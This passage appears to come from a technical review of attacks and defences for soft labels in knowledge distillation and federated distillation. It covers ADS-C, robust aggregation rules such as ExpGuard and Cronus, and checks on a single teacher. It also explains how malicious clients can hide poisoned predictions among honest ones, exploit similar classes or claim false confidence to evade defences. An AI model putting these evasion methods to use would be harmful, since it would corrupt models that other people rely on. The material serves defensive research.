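A classifier's student receives every probability, while a language model's student receives only the sampled token, so the same distortion should affect the classifier's student more directly. Ullah and Khojasteh applied antidistillation sampling to classifiers and found that it hurt the teacher at least as much as the student. On CIFAR-100 with λ = 0.5, the teacher lost 12.2 points and the student lost 5.9.

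This happened because a classifier is much surer of some pictures than others. The top class's lead over the runner-up, measured in logits, was below 1 for 13.4% of CIFAR-100 pictures and above 15 for a tenth of them. The added term Δ was not adjusted for this lead, so the same strength that barely changed one picture's soft label gave another picture the wrong top class.

Their method, ADS-C, sets a separate strength for each picture. For every class j that is gaining on the top class, it computes

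(lead over class j − 0.05) / (rate at which Δ closes that lead)

and takes the smallest result, or the requested λ if that is smaller. The top class therefore always stays ahead, by at least 0.05 logits or by its original lead if that was smaller. Ullah and Khojasteh prove this for every possible input, so the defence can't change the teacher's accuracy.

Suppose Δ for the cat photograph is 0 for cat, 1 for dog, 2 for deer and 5 for ship. The three limits are 1.20, 1.13 and 0.62, so the service uses a strength of 0.62. It returns cat 0.35, ship 0.34, dog 0.19 and deer 0.12, which keeps cat as the top answer by a narrow margin.

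The copier has no true labels and trains at T = 1. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | No defence | ADS-C, λ = 1 | ADS-C, λ = 3 | Top answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3 | 37.2 | 30.0 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 64.7 | 51.8 | 81.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8 | 45.2 | 34.5 | – |

At λ = 3 the students lost 17.4, 29.6 and 13.3 points. Without the separate limits, the teacher would have had to lose 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points of its own accuracy to harm the students as much.

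Only users who read nothing but the top answer are unaffected by the distortion, although Ullah and Khojasteh say that users lose exactly nothing. When a rival class is only 0.05 logits behind, the top class can't have a probability above about 0.51. A user who sends uncertain cases to a human would therefore have to send almost every case. The second- and third-ranked answers are also unreliable.

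A bigger weakness of ADS-C, shown in the last column of the table, is that a copier who ignores the probabilities and trains on the top answers does as well as if there were no defence. On the two CIFAR datasets, training on the undistorted probabilities gained at most 0.3 points over training on the top answers, because these teachers are so confident. So although ADS-C harms a copier who trains on the soft labels, that copier can switch to the top answers and lose almost nothing.

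To protect against this second copier, the service must give some wrong answers. In one variant, it drops the limit for a random tenth of the pictures. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the accuracy of the copier who used only top answers from 47.0% to 38.5%, and lowered the teacher's by 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the copier lost about as much accuracy as the teacher.

### Why a correct top answer doesn't protect the student

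ADS-C shows that wrong-class probabilities can greatly harm a student even when the teacher's top answer stays the same. Softness alone doesn't explain the harm, since merely softening the outputs harmed the CIFAR-10 student much less and even helped the CIFAR-100 student by revealing real resemblances between classes. A softened label can spread the remaining probability over many classes, whereas ADS-C often raises one wrong class's probability almost to that of the right one. The nasty teacher's outputs have similar extra peaks.

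A rough calculation supports this explanation. Without the limits, at λ = 3, the teachers lost 90% of their correct answers on CIFAR-100, 84% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on Tiny-ImageNet. With the limits, those answers stay correct but become near-ties. If a student chose at random between the two classes in every near-tie and answered the rest as before, it would keep 55%, 58% and 71% of its original accuracy on the three datasets, respectively. The real students kept 63%, 64% and 72%. The calculation is rough partly because the copier submitted the teacher's own training pictures, where the teacher is probably more confident and near-ties are rarer.

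The results are weaker evidence about which wrong class is most harmful. Ullah and Khojasteh report that the class ADS-C raises most is one the teacher ranked sixth or lower for 98% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 63% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Picking a wrong class at random would give 96% and 56%, so ADS-C picks dissimilar classes barely more often than chance would. In one example it raised ship for a picture of a dog, but they don't compare that with raising cat by the same amount.

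Applying the full distortion only to the pictures where the teacher's top class had the smallest lead lowered the CIFAR-100 student's accuracy from 30.0% to 29.2% at most, and the teacher lost 6.0 points. Distorting randomly chosen pictures instead lowered the student to 25.9%, with about the same loss for the teacher. Uncertain pictures are the easiest for a malicious client to flip in a federated average, but flipping them seems to teach a student little that is new, because their undistorted soft labels were already close to a tie.

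## Detecting and limiting corrupted soft labels

A server that receives soft labels from clients usually can't rerun their models, but it can reject scores far larger than a working classifier needs and give less weight to clients whose labels differ from the others'. Someone who distils from a single teacher has no other teachers to compare it with, so they need trusted labels or a second model.

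### Checks on form

The simplest defence is to accept only valid probability vectors, whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. If clients send logits, the server can clip them to a fixed range or apply softmax to each client's scores before averaging. The table shows how these checks affect PCFDLA, the attack that raises the runner-up class with large scores. For the cat photograph, 30% of clients send +10 for dog and −10 for every other class. The clipping range, ±3.15, is the narrowest that leaves the honest logits unchanged.

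| What the server averages | Average: cat | Average: dog | Malicious clients needed to put dog first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | 0.01 | 0.99 | Any share, with large enough scores |
| Logits clipped to ±3.15 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 17% |
| Probabilities | 0.49 | 0.44 | 33% |

Converting logits to probabilities removes the advantage of very large values, because +10 and +1,000 both become a probability of about 1 for dog. Clipping works less well, and a real server would need a much wider range than the one used here, because a confident classifier's top logit can exceed the runner-up by more than 15. The wider range would also give malicious clients more influence over uncertain pictures.

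Softmax has to be applied to each client's scores before they are averaged. The versions of DS-FL and FedDF that Yu and colleagues tested apply it only afterward, when one client's huge scores may already have determined the result.

Whoever trains the student should also soften the labels, so that their source can't gain influence by leaving them unsoftened. The trainer can ask for probabilities at T = 1, take their logarithms, divide by the training temperature and apply softmax. This doesn't help if the source puts probability 1 on a single class, because no temperature softens a hard label.

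These checks limit the size of each client's vote but not which classes it favors. FDLA's rotated scores therefore pass, as do the labels from LMA and CPA, which put probability 1 on an unlikely or dissimilar class.

### Reducing the influence of outliers

A distant prediction pulls a mean harder than a nearby one does. The geometric median avoids this because every prediction pulls on it with the same strength, regardless of distance. It is the soft label y with the smallest total distance to the clients' predictions, Σ‖Yᵢ − y‖, and the server finds it by numerical search. If the honest clients are a majority and all send the same prediction for the cat photograph, the geometric median is exactly that prediction, whatever the other clients send. The protection therefore depends on an honest majority whose predictions are close together, which usually requires those clients to have similar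 data.

Taking the median of each class separately is simpler but can give an invalid soft label, because the medians may not add up to 1. Roux and colleagues give the example of three predictions, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), whose class medians are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir (2026), in *FedEMA-Distill*, solve this by dividing the medians by their sum. With 25% of clients malicious, they report 78.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using medians and 50.0% using the mean, compared with 80.4% without attackers.

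The attackers in the paper only flipped labels or sent random logits. The set-up is also puzzling, because the paper describes dividing 10,000 public pictures evenly among 20 clients. Each picture would then have a prediction from only one client, so taking the median would change nothing.

Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Cronus*, filter out suspicious predictions before averaging. For each public picture, the server takes these steps:

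1. It computes the mean of the predictions and the direction in which they vary most (the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix).
2. It measures how far each prediction lies from the mean along that direction.
3. It discards the farthest predictions and repeats the calculation with the rest.
4. It averages the predictions that remain.

To shift the mean without sending obvious outliers, malicious clients must all bias their predictions in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. In the version that Roux and colleagues tested, the server discards a quarter of the predictions, then keeps discarding until half remain.

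The underlying theorem assumes that the honest predictions come from a single distribution with a variance of at most σ² in any direction. With enough clients, the error is then on the order of σ√α, regardless of the number of classes. Roux and colleagues point out that these assumptions don't hold for FedDistill, so the cut-offs are a rule of thumb. The rule discards half the predictions even when every client is honest. Without attackers, Chang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clients reached an average accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 88.4% for ordinary weight averaging. Part of that gap may come from sharing predictions instead of weights.

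Cronus and the geometric median treat each picture separately. Roux and colleagues' ExpGuard uses all the pictures and remembers earlier rounds. Every client starts with the same weight, and in each round the server does the following:

1. It gives each client an outlier score σᵢ, which adds up how far its predictions lie from the robust estimate over the whole public dataset.
2. It multiplies the client's weight by e^(−σᵢ).
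3. It averages the predictions using the new weights.

The version that worked best, "ExpGuard with filtering", scores each client by its distance along Cronus's direction of greatest variance, but the server discards no clients. If each malicious client scores 1 higher than each honest one in every round, then after three rounds a malicious client has one twentieth of the weight of an honest one. A malicious group that makes up 45% of the clients then has less than 4% of the total weight.

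ExpGuard relies on honest clients outnumbering malicious ones, scoring lower than them overall, and keeping the same identities from round to round. Roux and colleagues tested it only with clients whose data came from the same distribution. Chang and colleagues had already used just two malicious clients to break older rules that weight clients by their distance from the mean, but their attack needs arbitrarily large values, which a probability vector can't contain.

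Yu and colleagues' defence compares clients class by class:

1. The server averages each client's logits over the public pictures of one class.
2. A clustering method groups clients with similar averages, and the server takes the largest group to be honest.
3. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's average and the centre of that group.
4. Softmax turns the similarities into weights, with a temperature that controls how steeply they fall.
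5. The server averages each client's weights over all classes and uses the result to combine the logits.

Here the honest clients must form the largest group, not just a majority of all clients. If differences in their data split an honest 70% into three equal groups of about 23% each, the malicious 30%, who act alike, become the largest group.

The weights also fall less when a client swaps similar classes. For the cat photograph, a client that swaps the logits of cat and dog keeps 90% of an honest client's weight at a temperature of 1 and 33% at 0.1. A client that swaps cat and ship keeps 50% at a temperature of 1 and 0.1% at 0.1. Yu and colleagues assume in their security argument that a harmful attack has a cosine similarity close to −1, but the cat-dog swap has a similarity of 0.89 and the cat-ship swap 0.30. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the logits, so a client that multiplies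 its logits by ten keeps the same weight and has ten times the effect, unless a check on form limits them first.

Yu and colleagues report that, on MNIST with 30% of clients malicious, the defended systems were about as accurate as they were without an attack. They divided the data equally among the clients and did not test the defence on clients with very different data.

### Results with nearly half the clients malicious

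The table gives Roux and colleagues' results for FedDistill with nine malicious clients out of 20, as accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and attack | No attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, LMA | 80.2 | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| CINIC-10, CPA | 80.2 | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, LMA | 87.7 | 73.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
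| CIFAR-10, CPA | 87.7 | 68.4 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100, LMA | 66.8 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 44.6 | 57.2 |

ExpGuard with filtering did best in every row and recovered nearly all the lost accuracy except on CIFAR-100. The computation takes only about three seconds per round on CIFAR-100 and less on the other datasets.

Such results depend heavily on the attack, as tests of Cronus show. In Chang and colleagues' own tests, the strongest attack lowered Cronus's CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 2.1 points, even with 15 malicious clients and 16 honest ones. CPA, an attack designed for shared predictions, lowered it by 13 points.

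Roux and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that ExpGuard significantly improves every aggregation rule. On CINIC-10, adding it to the geometric median lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.8% under LMA and raised it from 71.2% to 71.9% under CPA. On CIFAR-10 under CPA, ExpGuard reached only 10.7% accuracy with the geometric median and 2.3% with Cronus.

One possible reason is that ExpGuard's weights carry over between rounds. If the reference point settles near the malicious predictions, honest clients get high outlier scores and lose influence in later rounds. These low figures may also contain mistakes, since the same table repeats the CINIC-10 results for the mean in its CIFAR-10 column.

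### Attacks hidden among honest predictions

An attacker can try to evade defences that look for outliers by keeping its predictions within the range of the honest ones, as the HIPS versions of LMA and CPA do. The next table shows accuracy with ExpGuard and filtering, again with nine of 20 clients malicious.

| Dataset | No attack | LMA | LMA, hidden | CPA | CPA, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
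| CINIC-10 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 57.2 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 46.4 |

Hiding made both attacks more effective on all three datasets, although it limited what the attackers could send. The difference was small on CIFAR-10 and large on CIFAR-100. Honest clients probably disagree more when there are 100 classes, which gives attackers a wider range to hide in.

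Roux and colleagues found the plain mean slightly more resilient to these hidden attacks than ExpGuard with filtering. Rules that discount outliers favor predictions that agree, and malicious clients can create agreement by all copying one honest client's prediction. If nine of 20 clients are malicious, that prediction appears ten times. The geometric median then equals it exactly, because the other ten predictions can't outweigh ten identical ones, whereas the mean gives it only half the weight.

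A server could look for uploads that are suspiciously alike, since separately trained models rarely give identical probabilities. FoolsGold, an earlier defence described in *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), does this for model updates. It assumes that malicious clients resemble each other, whereas Yu and colleagues' clustering assumes that the largest group of similar clients is honest.

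### Similar classes and honest disagreement

Clients with different data disagree even without an attack, mostly about similar classes. Suppose a client has nine times as many dogs as cats, and its model reflects those frequencies. Without tampering, it would predict dog 0.69 and cat 0.27 for the cat photograph. An attacker who swapped the cat and dog scores would send almost the same prediction, dog 0.70 and cat 0.20. The client would rank dog first if it had more than 3.5 times as many dogs as cats, but it would need more than 23 times as many ships as cats to rank ship first.

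Such imbalances are common in experiments. Reguieg and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly in one standard way, which gave a typical client pictures from only five of the ten classes, with about two thirds of its data from a single class. A client trained without pictures of cats may label every cat a dog with high confidence. No rule based only on the predictions can distinguish this client from an attacker who sends the same predictions.

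The geometric median also offers less protection when honest clients disagree. Suppose seven honest clients give an unclear picture cat probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40, with the rest on dog, and four malicious clients assign all their probability to dog. The geometric median is then 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, almost the same as the mean. If the malicious clients choose ship instead, cat stays first with about 0.60, and ship gets only 0.12, compared with 0.36 under the mean.

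Cronus's filter has the same weakness. Suppose nine of 20 clients are attackers who put all their probability on dog for the usual cat photograph, and one honest client is more confident than its peers, giving cat 0.85 and dog 0.08. Along the direction of greatest variance, that honest client lies 0.66 from the mean and the attackers lie 0.60 from it, so the filter discards the honest client first. If the attackers choose ship instead, the honest client lies 0.61 from the mean and the attackers 0.67, so the filter discards the attackers first.

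These calculations show why corruption toward a similar class should be harder to detect, but a search found no study that measures this for soft labels. Roux and colleagues tested neither similar-class targets nor clients with different data. The closest evidence is Dey and Islam's audit of hard labels, which left more of a backdoor in place when some pictures of one class already looked like the other.

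There is more evidence that differences between clients' data weaken defences in general, mostly from systems that share model updates. In *ProDiGy* (2025), three of ten clients were malicious and the clients had very different CIFAR-10 data. In the worst cases, the robust rules it was compared with often did no better than guessing. Sameera K. M. and colleagues explain that when clients' data differ, honest updates vary so much that poisoned ones can pass as normal. Their defence first learns what honest updates look like, but it assumes that no client is malicious during that phase.

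Methods that improve accuracy when client data differ can make corrupted soft labels worse. *Soft-Label Caching and Sharpening for Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (2025) reports that averaging such clients' predictions often gives an ambiguous soft label, and some systems sharpen the average in response. Sharpening helps if the top class is correct, but it makes the label more confidently wrong if it isn't. *FedCC* (2026) weights each prediction by the client's stated confidence that the image belongs to a class it knows, so a malicious client can gain weight by always claiming full confidence. If honest clients report an average confidence of 0.5, malicious clients that make up 30% of the total can get 46% of the weight this way.

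Trusted labels can help where comparing clients fails. In *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), every client includes a small batch of trusted pictures in its training, and the server excludes models whose confidence on those pictures differs too much from a reference model's. Jiang, Shen and colleagues report that this works when clients have very different data and 90% of them are malicious, because it doesn't depend on most clients being honest.

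FedGuard's clients upload models, but a server that receives only predictions could check them by mixing labelled pictures into the public dataset without revealing which they are. If a client gets cats wrong, for whatever reason, the server could ignore its predictions for cats and keep those for ships.

*CALM* (2026) uses no server. Clients receive each other's models and compute the soft labels themselves on their own labelled pictures. A malicious client therefore cannot falsify scores after its model has computed them, although it could still send a corrupt model. Sending models also loses the small uploads that make sharing predictions attractive.

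### Checking a single teacher

Someone who distils from only one teacher can't use a majority vote among teachers to catch its errors, and much of the evidence on handling faulty teachers concerns accidental rather than deliberate errors. The simplest check is to compare the teacher's answers with trusted labels. *REDistill* (2026) describes earlier methods that use true labels to adjust the teacher's logits.

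Correcting the top class can still leave the other probabilities wrong. If the false soft label is cat 0.03, dog 0.70, deer 0.20 and ship 0.07, swapping the cat and dog probabilities puts cat first but makes dog the least likely class. ADS-C always keeps the teacher's top class, so checking whether that class is correct would miss most of the outputs it alters.

The trainer can also lower β to reduce the effect of any remaining false labels. To counter a deliberate backdoor, β may have to be very low. Jha and colleagues' softFLIP backdoor still worked on most trucks when the true label had a weight of 0.8, roughly equivalent to a β of 0.25. It weakened sharply only at a weight of 0.9, or a β of about 0.11. Lowering β that far probably also removes much of the benefit that an uncorrupted teacher would provide.

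REDistill lowers the influence of individual examples where the teacher's prediction looks unreliable. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on 14 teacher-student pairs. A false label designed to look plausible might not look unreliable, so the method might not lower its influence.

A trainer with two teachers can find pictures on which they disagree, and a third teacher can show which one is the exception. If two uncorrupted teachers give the usual soft label for the cat photograph and the third gives the false one above, the mean of the three labels is cat 0.48 and dog 0.37, while their geometric median is the usual label. This works only if the teachers are independent, because models fine-tuned from the same poisoned original could share its errors. The closest evidence comes from the federated experiments, which had many more teachers.

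A trainer can look for unusual confusions by averaging the teacher's soft labels over all pictures of each class and comparing the averages with those of a small model trained on trusted data. If the teacher gives cat pictures an average ship probability of 0.20 and the trusted model gives them 0.03, something is probably wrong. This check is useful because averaging doesn't cancel out consistent errors, which do the most damage. A difference between 0.30 and 0.20 for dog is harder to interpret, since two uncorrupted teachers could differ by that much.

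The teacher's confidence on difficult pictures may also be informative. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies students trained to withstand deliberately altered pictures. When the teacher was confident about examples the student couldn't learn, the student memorised noise and became less robust. This happened much less when the teacher was unsure about those examples, and its uncertainty on them strongly predicted the student's robustness. The paper uses this uncertainty to choose between robust teachers, so its value for detecting falsified labels is unknown.

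After training, the trainer should measure the student's errors separately for each class, because overall accuracy can hide the student's failure on a whole class, as it did in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments. Detecting smaller changes takes more test pictures. If an uncorrupted student mistakes 10% of cats for dogs and the trainer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 25 test cats give an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 30%, but the same chance of noticing a rise to 15% takes about 250. This test would still miss a backdoor unless the test pictures contained its trigger.
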